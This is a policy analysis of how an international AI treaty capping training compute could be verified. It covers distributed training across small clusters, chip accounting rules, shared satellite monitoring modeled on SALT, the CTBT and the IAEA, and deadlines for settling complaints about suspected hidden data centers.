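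A hundred such clusters working together would need about 18 days at 40 percent utilization, if they lost nothing in coordination. They would contain 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues cite. Each cluster would contribute 10^22 FLOP, and the draft requires parties to report only runs above that amount. Parties would not have to report any of it if the agreement counted each cluster's work as a separate run, but the run would be at the ceiling if the agreement counted the work together.

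### What slow connections cost

A hundred small clusters are less productive than one large cluster with the same number of chips, because they sit idle while results are exchanged and the model improves less per operation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which draws on more than 100 papers, reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that a hundred sites would need about 2.5 times as many operations as one site to produce an equally good model, and 10,000 sites about six times as many. Matching a 10^24 FLOP run that takes 18 days at a single site would then take a hundred sites about 45 days.

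If an agreement limits training FLOP, these extra operations count toward the limit. A distributed run that reaches the limit would therefore produce a weaker model than a single-site run using the same FLOP. This is a reason not to set a lower limit for distributed training, as long as the limit applies to the total FLOP across all sites.

Experience with such training is still limited. By the end of 2025, the largest public training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models. The compute used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while compute for the leading models had recently grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI still thought internet-based runs were unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because the small companies and volunteers behind them would struggle to gather enough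 chips.

That forecast is reassuring for an agreement that limits only the very largest models, but much less so for MIRI's draft, because the biggest of those public runs was already more than halfway to 10^24 FLOP. The forecast is also of little use for predicting what governments could do, since they could gather chips more easily than volunteers can.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect the most advanced training runs. Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic about controls on computing power, because the new methods change how developers can use chips but do not reduce the number they need. This supports Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips, which they base partly on the fact that many data centers can act as one.

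### Five ways to write the rule

Drafters can add up the computation used to train a model, or the chips an owner controls, across sites. They can also regulate the links between sites or rely on a general promise.

| Rule | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total for each training run | Applies the ceiling to the whole model | Requires evidence that the sites worked together |
| Total for each owner or controller | Requires no knowledge of what the chips compute | Does not cover separate owners who cooperate |
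| Duty to report linked sites | Costs honest companies little | A dishonest owner will not report |
| Limit on bandwidth | Inspectors can check the equipment | Becomes less effective as training needs less communication |
| General good-faith clause | Covers methods nobody foresaw | Leaves the parties to argue about its meaning |

A compute ceiling must apply to the total used in each training run, because under any other way of counting, a developer could evade it by splitting up the work. Article IV of MIRI's draft already counts this way. Its definition of a training run does not mention place or owner, so a run can include work at many sites. The definition does not specify whether successive rounds of training on the same model count together, and a final text should say that they do.

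This rule would be easier to verify if each multi-site run had a registration number. Every participating site would include the number in its monthly records, so the other parties could add up the run's total computation. Registration numbers help only with known sites. Baker and colleagues treat accounting for the use of known data centers as a separate task from ruling out large, scattered collections of chips elsewhere.

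Counting all of an owner's chips together helps cover small sites that would otherwise stay off the register. If one company controlled the hundred 16-chip clusters, it would have to declare all 1,600 chips, whether or not they were connected, and nobody would have to prove what the chips had been computing. The burden would fall partly on organizations that pose no danger. For example, a chain of 20 hospitals with two H100s in each would have to declare its 40 chips. A simple inventory should be enough in such cases, without moving the chips or sending inspectors to every hospital.

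The word "owner" would cause trouble in countries where the state owns many companies and universities, as in China, because on a literal reading much of the public sector could count as a single owner. The agreement should instead add up chips by the organization that directs their use.

A duty to report linked sites would work like the duty to declare data centers, and any omission would itself be a violation. It suits large companies, which plan their networks long in advance and often announce them. The duty should apply before joint training starts, because MIRI's register needs updating only every 90 days, so an 18-day run could begin and end between two updates. The draft's separate duty to report large runs in advance reduces this gap but does not expressly require the report to list the sites.

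Bandwidth limits would make joint training harder instead of just requiring owners to report it. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very narrow connection to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions in text but could not efficiently join a larger training run. They think engineers could set this up with minor changes to existing technology and without showing inspectors any code. Article VII of MIRI's draft would let its technical body impose such limits.

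According to Kryś and colleagues, newer training methods often let sites synchronize up to 500 times less intensively. A bandwidth limit based on older methods might therefore slow honest users without preventing joint training. Such limits are best suited to declared sites whose owners say they only run finished models, because inspectors can check the equipment there and the parties can revise the limit.

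### Chips in other countries

A company can train a model on chips abroad by renting them from a cloud provider, and up to three governments may then be responsible. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Their rule on restricted research would require each of the three states to prevent the part that takes place in its jurisdiction. The same approach would work for training.

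MIRI's ceiling on training is less explicit. Each party must prevent prohibited runs by any entity "within its jurisdiction", which leaves room for argument about whether a company's foreign subsidiary is covered. When a run is split across several cloud providers, each provider knows only about its own customer's share of the work, and Kryś and colleagues think such a run will be hard to detect unless the providers share information. Competing companies in rival countries are unlikely to exchange customer records directly, but they could report large training jobs to the agreement's technical body, which could compare the reports.

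MIRI's draft deals with non-parties mainly by restricting exports. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Non-parties could still rent chips located in parties' territory, since those chips would be monitored. Scher and colleagues note that parties could ban this too if necessary.

The reverse case, in which a party's company rents chips in a country that has not joined, is more dangerous because no inspector has a right to visit the chips and an export ban does not remove those already there. A party could forbid its companies to conduct large training runs abroad unless the site accepts the agreement's monitoring. Taiwan is a precedent for monitoring without membership. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Scher and colleagues point out that it admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement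 with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Allies may object, as the Europeans did in 1977. A friendly country that had built data centers for American customers would have to accept foreign inspectors or lose much of that business. The United States would need to consult such countries before signing, and the text should state which sales and services remain lawful. An illustrative clause might read:

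> (1) All computation used to train one model counts as one training run, wherever and whenever it takes place and whoever owns the chips. (2) All chips used under one organization's direction count together when determining whether it must declare them. (3) A Party shall notify the other Parties before separate sites begin a joint training run above [threshold], list the sites, and ensure that each site's records identify the run. (4) No Party shall permit its companies, or foreign companies they control, to conduct a training run above [threshold] on chips that are not monitored under this Agreement. (5) No Party shall circumvent this Agreement through another state or in any other way. Exports and services that the Annex permits are not circumvention.

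Paragraph 2 would not cover independent owners who secretly pooled their chips. Their joint run would still count as one run under paragraph 1, but the other parties would probably need purchase records or an informant to discover it.

### The proposed ban on research

To keep distributed training from improving, Article VIII of MIRI's draft would also restrict research on distributed or decentralized methods that would allow superintelligence to emerge outside monitored facilities, and on training methods designed to evade the compute limits. The agreement's technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which to permit under supervision. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

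Scher and colleagues argue that limits on hardware will not last if training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same margin of safety, the parties would have to lower the 16-chip threshold at the same rate, which would bring it below a single H100 within three years. Governments would eventually have to monitor consumers' computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Better methods for combining small clusters would make the problem worse.

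One objection is that the ban comes too late. Google and others have already published much of the research, and Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that startups working on decentralized training had raised about $145 million. A ban could slow further progress, but researchers would keep the knowledge they already have. Enforcing it in the United States would also raise free speech questions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unresolved whether the closest American precedent, the automatic secrecy of nuclear weapons information, is constitutional.

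The research also has legitimate uses. Kryś and colleagues suggest that decentralized training could let the owners of private data contribute to a model without sharing the data itself. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents it as a way for networks of smaller actors to train capable models without centralized infrastructure. Countries with few large data centers could reasonably suspect that a ban was meant to preserve the American and Chinese lead. A broad ban might even restrict research on detecting prohibited runs.

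The strength of these objections depends on the agreement's purpose. The halt MIRI wants could last for decades, and hardware limits could hardly stay effective that long without some control over research. An agreement that only capped the largest training runs would gain less from a research ban, and could limit its restrictions to tools built specifically to defeat its monitoring.

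## Unequal monitoring capacity and a shared monitoring agency

Because companies can rent chips in many countries, an AI agreement will probably need many members, and most of them will have no reconnaissance satellites. A ban on interfering with national technical means (NTM) does little for a state that has few of them. Suppose 50 states join and five of them can monitor others from orbit. Every member promises the other 49 not to interfere with their NTM, but only a tenth of these promises go to states that can monitor from orbit.

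The SALT agreements avoided this problem because both parties had satellites, and each accepted being watched in return for watching the other. A state without satellites gives up the same freedom to hide but learns only what the satellite powers choose to tell it. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) quotes George Ignatieff, who represented Canada on the UN Security Council during the Six-Day War of 1967, on the "ridiculous position of having to read the New York Times" while the superpowers had up-to-date information about the fighting.

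The SALT wording on concealment could make the inequality worse. A net over a cooling plant might block a commercial camera but not an American radar satellite. The host could then argue that the net does not impede verification, even though a country that relies on commercial images can no longer see the plant. Drafters can fix this by also forbidding concealment from any monitoring the members share.

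### The French proposal of 1978

In May 1978, at the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency within the UN system that would help verify disarmament agreements and investigate disputes. The French Government pointed out in a memorandum that two countries collected the information from observation satellites and could look wherever they chose.

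The agency would have needed the consent of all parties to help verify an existing treaty. If one state accused another of cheating, the agency would have needed the accused state's permission to investigate, although the Security Council could also have taken up the case.

A group of government experts then studied the idea. Their first conclusions, in the United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979), called for images with a resolution of 3 to 5 meters to reveal large weapons and facilities, and about half a meter to identify most types of armament. The experts warned that satellites could not verify some treaties, such as the ban on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed. They left open how the agency should handle sensitive images.

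Their final study, in 1981, estimated the cost of the three stages that France had suggested. Dorn summarizes the figures.

| Stage | What the agency would add | Cost in 1980 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A center to interpret images from members' satellites | $8 million to set up and $25–30 million a year to run, plus any charge for images |
| 2 | Its own receiving stations | $6–8 million to build each station and about $2 million a year to run it |
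| 3 | Its own satellites | About $1 billion for three; $1.5 billion over ten years for one that could maneuver and take close-up pictures, including development and ground facilities |

Prices have roughly quadrupled since then, so the first stage would now cost about $100–120 million a year to run. The experts expected even the most expensive version to cost well under 1 percent of the world's annual arms spending. The close-up satellite alone would have cost $150 million a year, or about 0.04 percent of the roughly $400 billion the world then spent on its armed forces.

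### Why the superpowers declined

The agency had broad support, but not from the United States or the Soviet Union, whose satellites it needed. In December 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the proposal, with both countries among the 18 abstentions. When France asked in 1982 for practical arrangements, 126 states voted in favor and nine, including the Soviet Union, voted against. The United States abstained again. The Secretary-General reported the next year that the Assembly would have to decide on a legal process for creating the agency, and the proposal went no further.

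The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable", according to Dorn. It doubted that members could agree on how to make decisions or who should control the images. It also argued that analysts often need information from other sources to interpret a picture, and that the parties to an agreement were best placed to verify it. The Soviet Union objected that the agency would monitor countries without any link to actual disarmament. The French timetable was also awkward because its first stage relied on American images, and President Carter did not publicly acknowledge that the United States had reconnaissance satellites until that October.

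Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter and supported the refusal, later decided it had been a mistake. "We wanted exclusive control over the data," he wrote in 1985. By then other countries were building satellites, and he thought the United States could safely share much of its older technology. He proposed an agency that would regularly receive certain American images, no matter whose actions they revealed. The United States could withhold other images to protect a secret system.

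The American point about interpretation is still a good one, especially for AI, because a picture of a data hall shows little about the chips inside. The objection about control was partly self-interested, but an AI agency would also have to settle who can see which information.

Smaller states wanted different things. Most of the 38 governments that sent the UN their views in 1979 supported the agency without reservation. Egypt, India and Spain offered to join. Austria, Canada and Japan were among those that wanted the superpowers to cooperate. One government complained of the "de facto exclusion of almost all States" from observing the nuclear forces that threatened them. (Dorn attributes the complaint to Australia, but his lists of replies include Austria and not Australia.) The Netherlands was sympathetic at first, but by 1982 it doubted that all countries would accept such indiscriminate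 collection of information.

A country's view may also change once it has its own satellites. France launched its first military reconnaissance satellite in 1995. During the test-ban negotiations the following year, it told the Conference on Disarmament that information from NTM could make up for limitations in the shared monitoring network. According to SLDinfo's *CTBT Holdouts*, Chinese negotiators in the same talks wanted to remove the treaty's explicit authorization of NTM but eventually conceded the point. China now has a large satellite fleet, so it may object less to such a clause today, though this is a guess based on its capabilities.

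### The test-ban network and the IAEA

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) combines protected national technical means (NTM) with a shared monitoring network. The network's stations detect ground vibrations, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive material. Host countries own and operate the stations, and the treaty's organization pays most of the costs.

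According to *Article IV*, the US government's legal analysis of the treaty's verification article, every party has equal access to all the data, raw and processed. A government with no satellites can therefore examine the same seismic record as the United States, if it has people who can interpret it. The organization's technical staff analyze the data but may not declare that a party has broken the treaty, so governments make that judgment.

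Some negotiators wanted to exclude NTM because they expected the states with the best systems to use them in a discriminatory way, but the United States insisted on including NTM. The compromise recognizes NTM but requires states to use it with "respect for the sovereignty of States", a phrase that Washington believes changes nothing. The ban on interference covers both the network and NTM, and a party can base a request for an on-site inspection on either. This is a useful model for an AI agreement because a state without its own satellites can request an inspection using shared evidence.

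The network works even though the treaty has never entered into force. According to VCDNP (2026), a research center in Vienna, the network has more than 300 stations and detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. But inspections cannot begin until nine more states, including the United States and China, ratify the treaty. An AI agreement could also start shared monitoring before it enters into force, but it should avoid a ratification rule like the treaty's, which lets any one of 44 states block the rest.

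Even with shared sensors, countries remain unequal in their ability to detect nuclear tests. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its own ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to allegations that China secretly conducts muffled tests. If American sensors detected a test too small for the shared network, most members would have to trust the American account.

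The model's sensors also transfer poorly to AI, because distant stations cannot detect a data center's vibrations. A shared AI network would need satellites or on-site meters. Such a network can add new types of sensors over time, just as the CTBT allows its parties to consider adding satellites.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) depends more on what individual members choose to give it. Scher and colleagues cite two cases in which members' intelligence helped the agency: Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium. In the North Korean case, the agency's own analysis of plutonium samples had already cast doubt on the country's declaration, so it did not have to rely on American satellite pictures alone.

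Intelligence from a member can also be false. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA compared them with genuine correspondence and concluded within weeks that they were forgeries. The United States had received the documents secondhand, so even a member acting in good faith can pass on planted evidence. Fake records from a data center would be harder to expose if the shared monitoring agency had no genuine ones to compare them with.

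### What other members would get under MIRI's draft

Like the IAEA, the paper version of MIRI's draft treaty relies on intelligence from members, but it shares the results much less equally. The United States and China get unfiltered access, and other members have no right to the same. The two-member Executive Council may invite selected members to a discussion and give them the sensitive information they need for it.

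In return, the other members would reveal a great deal. An Indian company that wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to submit its training code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The draft restricts copying the data, but the technical body would still share information about the run with Washington and Beijing. India would reveal some of its companies' methods to the home governments of their strongest competitors.

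The arrangement benefits poorer members because only Executive Council members pay for the technical body. It also makes the body financially dependent on the countries it most needs to monitor.

The rule on unfiltered sharing would probably reduce the intelligence the technical body receives. Suppose Japan photographs a suspicious building in China. If it sends the picture to the body, the body must pass it to Beijing, along with anything Japan disclosed about how it found the site. So Japan would be more likely to give the picture only to Washington. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues cite the "third party rule" used by intelligence services, under which a recipient needs the source's permission to pass information on. But their Article X overrides that rule for the United States and China.

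Scher and colleagues did not give the technical body a self-sufficient intelligence capability, partly because it would be unprecedented and partly because they rely on the parties' own incentives to monitor each other. The second reason overlooks that a party may want to monitor others but lack the means. Ireland, for example, hosts many large data centers and has as much reason as anyone to fear superintelligence, but it has no reconnaissance satellites.

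The version in *If Anyone Builds It* suits middle powers somewhat better. Officials of the international agency conduct its challenge inspections. Its Article X does not require the agency to send everything to the United States and China, but it does not guarantee data to other members either. Both versions could guarantee every member a basic set of data without reducing what the United States and China receive.

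### Four designs for an AI monitoring agency

A shared monitoring agency could operate its own sensors, buy commercial images, receive members' intelligence, or give all members a right to agreed data. It could combine these designs, but they have different weaknesses.

| Design | What weaker states gain | Bias and false evidence | Leaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own satellites and meters | Evidence that no single member controls | Members may fight over where to look | Depends on who receives the data | Highest |
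| Commercial images | Pictures they can check themselves | Suppliers' governments may restrict sales | Low risk, since others can buy the same pictures | Low for known sites, high for searches |
| Members' intelligence only | Whatever satellite powers disclose | Highest risk | May expose sources | Low |
| Right to shared data | The same basic record as everyone else | Lower, if members can check the originals | Rises with the number of recipients | Low, once monitoring exists |

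Owning satellites is less attractive than it was in 1981. Dorn cites a Swedish researcher's argument that the agency's satellites would eventually have to match those of the superpowers to confirm or refute the superpowers' accusations. For data centers this standard is probably too high, because companies now sell commercial satellite images that show details of about 30 centimeters, sharper than the half meter that the UN experts wanted. A new agency could make better use of its first money by hiring analysts and installing meters at declared sites.

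Commercial images are a cheap way to check known sites. If the agency bought monthly images of 500 data centers, covering 25 square kilometers around each, it would pay about $2.3 million a year at $15 per square kilometer, the low end of the prices reported by the Federation of American Scientists. At $300 per square kilometer, it would pay $45 million. Searching for unknown sites is much more expensive. Photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million at the lowest price, and would miss any site where construction began the next month.

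The IAEA buys commercial satellite images and employs analysts to study them. A report by SKI, then Sweden's nuclear regulator, described the work of an image analysis unit, which included enhancing and interpreting images, keeping a reference database and comparing results with field inspections. An AI agency could begin the same way, and buy from companies in several countries so that no single government could cut off its supply. It could also order images of irrelevant places so that the companies could not easily tell which sites it suspected.

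An agency that only receives intelligence from its members would be the easiest for a powerful member to steer. That member could report a rival's hidden cluster and keep quiet about an ally's. If the agency bought its own satellite images, it could check some of these reports, but it would need workload records or an inspection to check claims about what the chips were computing.

An agency with its own staff and equipment would not necessarily be independent either. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s borrowed American planes and experts. In 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The Security Council replaced the commission later that year. An AI monitoring agency should therefore let several members examine its equipment and should not recruit most of its analysts from one country.

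A right to shared data helps weaker states most, but it carries a greater risk of leaks here than in the test-ban network. Detailed records from a data center may reveal how a company trains its models, while seismic readings contain few commercial secrets. If each of 50 governments had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking the records in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 64 percent, compared with about 4 percent for two governments. This is the best argument for MIRI's restricted circle, but it applies only to sensitive records, not to satellite pictures or a site's total number of chips.

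The agreement could therefore give everyone the less sensitive data and protect the rest. Its text might provide:

> (1) The Agency shall buy images from suppliers in at least three countries and give every Party the same images. It may hold back images of an undeclared site for up to 30 days. (2) Every Party shall receive the location, number of chips and power use of each declared site. The Annex shall specify who may see more detailed records. (3) A Party that gives the Agency intelligence may decide which other Parties see it. No finding of a violation may rest on that intelligence alone. (4) The bans on interference and concealment protect the Agency's monitoring as well as national technical means.

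If every party receives the same images, the party shown in them can answer an accusation. According to Dorn, a group of scientists at a 1982 meeting on the French proposal recommended the same rule. The 30-day delay gives the agency time to take more pictures of a site before the host learns that the agency is interested in it.

Paragraph 3 would let Japan share its image without China automatically being told, but China could not defend itself against evidence it had never seen. The agency should therefore treat such an image as a reason to buy its own. How members vote on an inspection would still determine whether anyone could look inside the site.

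### What public monitoring changes

Some of this monitoring no longer needs an agency. In *International Peace Through the Free Market*, Brown (1994) argued that satellites could do little for peace while a few governments controlled the technology. Brown expected better and cheaper commercial systems to widen access. In *Verification Systems from Outer Space*, Hashimoto (1994) called for reviving the French agency with both civilian and military satellites. Epoch AI now publishes estimates of data centers' power use that a small country can consult for free and compare with a superpower's claims.

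These estimates are valuable because outsiders can check how the analysts reached them. But they are rough, and Epoch AI's catalog of large sites leaves out the majority of advanced AI chips. A national intelligence service can supplement the same pictures with intercepted messages and informants. The 1979 American argument about interpretation therefore still holds, even though the pictures are no longer scarce.

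Methods that do not rely on satellites could reduce the gap further. The cryptographic proofs that Dong favors would suit smaller states because anyone with an ordinary computer and the right software can check them. The proofs would still not replace a search for hidden clusters.

Public monitoring also creates an inequality, because it reveals more about American data centers than about Chinese ones, which are less publicized. A shared agency should spend more of its image budget on countries with sparse public records. Otherwise it would mostly buy more images of sites that Epoch AI had already found.

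## Raising and settling complaints

A party that finds something suspicious, through its own satellites or those of a shared agency, needs a way to ask the host about it. The agreement has to settle how much evidence the party must show, how soon the host must answer, and what the party may do if the answer is unconvincing. The SALT agreements left most of this to private talks in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), while MIRI's drafts rely on deadlines and votes.

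### How the SCC worked

The SCC had an American and a Soviet delegation, each led by a commissioner. The delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The SCC's regulations, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its 1979 hearing, let a commissioner raise any matter within the SCC's remit, with advance notice when possible. They contained no voting rule, and no judge or neutral third party took part. A complaint therefore ended only when the government that made it was satisfied or stopped pressing.

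In Washington, an interagency group prepared the facts and options, and the President decided which complaints the US commissioners would raise. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner in 1979, told the senators that these decisions were ad hoc, with some limits. A complaint had to relate to the terms of an agreement; simply asking the Soviets what they were doing at some place, he said, "would lead to madness". It also should not endanger intelligence sources or concern something trivial.

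The SCC could not publish its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Sidney Graybeal, Buchheim's predecessor, said this gave neither commissioner a veto over what the US government published. Both men valued the privacy because it let the two sides discuss an ambiguous activity without outsiders concluding that the agreement was collapsing. Buchheim said that the Soviets tolerated the word "cheating" in the SCC but resented it in public. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that, because of the secrecy, the public heard specific charges in the press and only general reassurances in reply, and tended to believe the charges. Graybeal favored privacy while talks continued but thought the government should reconsider whether to publish the results, an approach that would also suit an AI agreement.

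### The record of the 1970s

The United States raised eight issues about Soviet compliance with SALT I, beginning at a special session in early 1975. One concerned silos of an unfamiliar design that American analysts had noticed in 1973. If the silos were for missiles, they violated the ban on new launchers. The Soviets said the silos were launch-control posts. American intelligence eventually supported this explanation, and Washington closed the matter in early 1977.

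In another case, the Soviets appeared to be using an air defense radar to track ballistic missiles, possibly as a step toward a forbidden missile defense. They denied any violation, but the activity stopped shortly after the Americans complained.

The clearest breach was a missed deadline. The Soviets had to dismantle old land-based launchers within four months of the start of sea trials for the new missile submarines replacing them. By early 1976 they were late with 41 launchers. They admitted this before the Americans could raise it, promised to finish by June 1, and agreed not to start sea trials of any more such submarines until they had finished. According to the State Department, they kept both promises.

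Buchheim wrote that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the activity or new information had eased American concerns. He and Graybeal had led the body they were describing, and the Senate was considering SALT II at the time. Buchheim also wrote that none of the Soviet practices had affected the strategic balance, so neither government had much reason to prolong these disputes. The record is good evidence that private talks can clear up misunderstandings and minor breaches, but weaker evidence that they can stop a violation the host considers important.

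The Soviets also insisted on raising about as many complaints as they faced. Graybeal thought this was one reason they asked about 177 obsolete American launchers, some of which the United States had already sold. A party that complains under an AI agreement should expect a complaint in return. Graybeal advised settling each complaint on its merits and not linking it to others.

### The public accusations of the 1980s

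Under President Reagan, the United States increasingly made its accusations in public. His directive of early 1987, published by the Office of the Historian, lists four reports to Congress in three years on Soviet noncompliance. The directive's findings range from a "violation" to a "likely violation" to an "ambiguous situation". This grading is useful because it separates strong charges from weak ones. The administration had already raised with Moscow every issue in the accompanying public report, so publicity supplemented the private channel.

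The most serious charge concerned a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and Krasnoyarsk is hundreds of kilometers from the border. The Soviets replied that the radar would track satellites, a purpose the treaty exempted. Steven Miller (1985), in *Salt Shakers*, doubted this explanation because the radar closely resembled existing Soviet early-warning stations. He suggested that the SCC might amend the treaty to allow each side one such radar, but saw no sign of serious talks. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

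One explanation for the SCC's decline is Soviet conduct. Miller wrote that the Soviets were exploiting gray areas in the agreements and refused to discuss American concerns about Krasnoyarsk even in the SCC. They also declined to discuss complaints under SALT II, including those about encrypted telemetry.

The other explanation is American politics. The Soviets refused to discuss SALT II because the United States had not ratified it. Reagan declared that one violation, the testing of a second new missile, could not be corrected, so the SCC had nothing to settle. A presidential advisory committee accused the Soviets of cheating 17 times, but Miller found that most of its report concerned breaches of the spirit of agreements or of unilateral commitments. He thought earlier presidents would have dismissed many such charges. Graybeal had warned the Senate in 1979 that the "spirit of the agreement"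 was an American invention that meant little to the Soviets.

Krasnoyarsk supports the first explanation, and the disputes over SALT II give more support to the second. The SCC's basic procedure had not changed, so its success in the 1970s had depended on both governments wanting to keep the agreements. Drafters cannot write that willingness into an AI agreement, but they can treat a refusal to answer as a breach in itself and give the complaining party a next step that the host cannot block.

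### How much evidence a complaint needs

Graybeal knew of no case in which the need to protect intelligence sources had prevented the United States from raising and defending a complaint. He did expect trouble over telemetry, and disputes over it followed in the 1980s. He also warned that the Soviets might use the SCC to find out what American intelligence had missed. If national security was at stake, he said, the government could always reveal its photographs, as it had done in the Cuban missile crisis.

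The more a complaining party asks for, the stronger the evidence should be. To ask a question, it should only have to name the place, the date and the obligation concerned. To request an inspection from a council, it should provide something the members can check, such as a commercial satellite image. A finding of violation should rest on what the inspectors themselves record. MIRI's drafts allow a challenge inspection on "credible information" but do not define the term, so a host could demand to know the source before accepting the information as credible.

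Requiring little evidence at the start also encourages parties to raise questions early. Analysts noticed the unfamiliar silos in 1973, but the United States took its first compliance complaints to the SCC more than a year later. Graybeal believed that delay breeds suspicion, but he also wanted the facts straight before anyone complained. Routine questions would make it easier to do both, because asking one accuses nobody and does less damage if the concern behind it is mistaken.

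### Deadlines and votes in MIRI's drafts

Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a host must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and clarify it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that MIRI chose a shorter period because digital developments spread quickly, and that even five days may be too long. Scher and colleagues hope that fast answers will persuade parties to wait for a ruling before attacking a suspected project.

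If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complaining party can ask the Executive Council for help, including a challenge inspection. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, but once the Council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Inspectors can carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. Article X also seems to allow a party to request an inspection without waiting for clarification, which a final text should state clearly.

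The two versions differ most in who can stop an inspection.

| Rule | Who can block an inspection? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus (paper version) | The United States or China | Inspecting either of them is voluntary |
| Majority of a 15-member council (website version) | Eight members, by voting no | A hostile majority could target one state |
| Veto by three-quarters (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Three-quarters of the council, within 12 hours | A weak request is hard to stop |
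| Fixed number as of right (New START) | Nobody, within the quota | Parties may use up the quota |

A consensus rule would make the agreement easier for the United States and China to sign, but it would let either country block an inspection of itself or an ally. This arrangement may be permanent, because MIRI's 2026 summary describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of those two countries. Adding members would not help, since each would also get a veto.

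In the version from *If Anyone Builds It*, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and a conference of all the parties elects ten more members. No single state could block an inspection by voting against it. But in both versions the host must approve the inspectors, so it could delay an inspection by rejecting them. Drafters should require the parties to agree on a list of inspectors in advance and forbid objections to those inspectors once someone has requested an inspection.

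In an agreement between only two states, a quota works better than a majority rule, because a majority would require both states to agree. New START let each side inspect declared sites up to 18 times a year without anyone's approval. An AI agreement could allow a smaller number of inspections at undeclared sites, perhaps five a year. With 50 members, five each could mean 245 inspections a year in one country, so a large agreement would also need a cap on inspections per country and a rule to stop the host's allies from using up that cap.

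### An unexplained heat signal

Suppose a thermal satellite shows an industrial building giving off about 20 megawatts of heat day and night. The building is not on the register of data centers. It could hold about 15,400 H100s, at 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or it could be a cryptocurrency mine whose machines cannot train AI models.

The watching state should first check its own evidence. The United States identified the gas-pipeline fires of 1975 this way, without having to raise the matter with Moscow. Here, analysts could compare the heat readings with commercial images and look for a permit or a power contract. If they found no explanation, their government could send the host the coordinates and ask whether the building contained AI chips, without mentioning the thermal satellite.

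The table shows how the question would proceed under the rules in Scher and colleagues' draft, assuming the Council takes two days to approve an inspection. The last column assumes that a secret training run began on the day the question was asked and used all the chips at 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Time | Step | If it is a mine | If it is an AI cluster | Training done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
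| 36 hours | Acknowledgment | Host promises an answer | Host promises an answer | 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5 days | Clarification | Host says it is a mine and offers a visit | Host says it is a mine and offers documents | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8 days | Inspection | Inspectors find mining machines | Inspectors find undeclared chips, or the host refuses entry | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

The host gives the same explanation whether the building holds a cryptocurrency mine or a secret cluster, but the two cases differ when the other state asks for evidence it can check. A mine's owner can let a technician open a few machines chosen at random, and can point to its earnings on the cryptocurrency's public ledger, though the ledger alone would not be enough because those earnings could come from another mine. A host with a secret cluster has to keep the technician out. Refusal would not prove a breach, since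 the building might also contain military equipment, but it would justify an inspection under managed access.

Under MIRI's draft, finding more than 16 H100s at an unregistered site would be enough to show a breach, so inspectors would not have to prove what the chips had computed. A host would struggle to remove 15,400 chips in 24 hours while other parties searched the trucks, though someone could still carry the model out on a small drive.

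If the building suddenly stops giving off heat after the watching state asks about it, that state should not treat the matter as closed. In the radar case, the United States could be satisfied with a halt in the suspicious activity, because the Soviets still needed many more visible tests to build a working defense. A cluster, however, may stop giving off heat because its training run is finished.

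The deadlines are therefore too slow for MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which this cluster would reach in 46 hours. They would work better for a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, which would take 19 days to reach, so inspectors who arrived on the eighth day could stop the run before it was half done. Shortening the clarification period from five days to two would still be too slow for the lower ceiling, and an honest government might need the full five days to get answers from a private company. Under an agreement with a low ceiling, the site has to be found during construction, before the chips start running.

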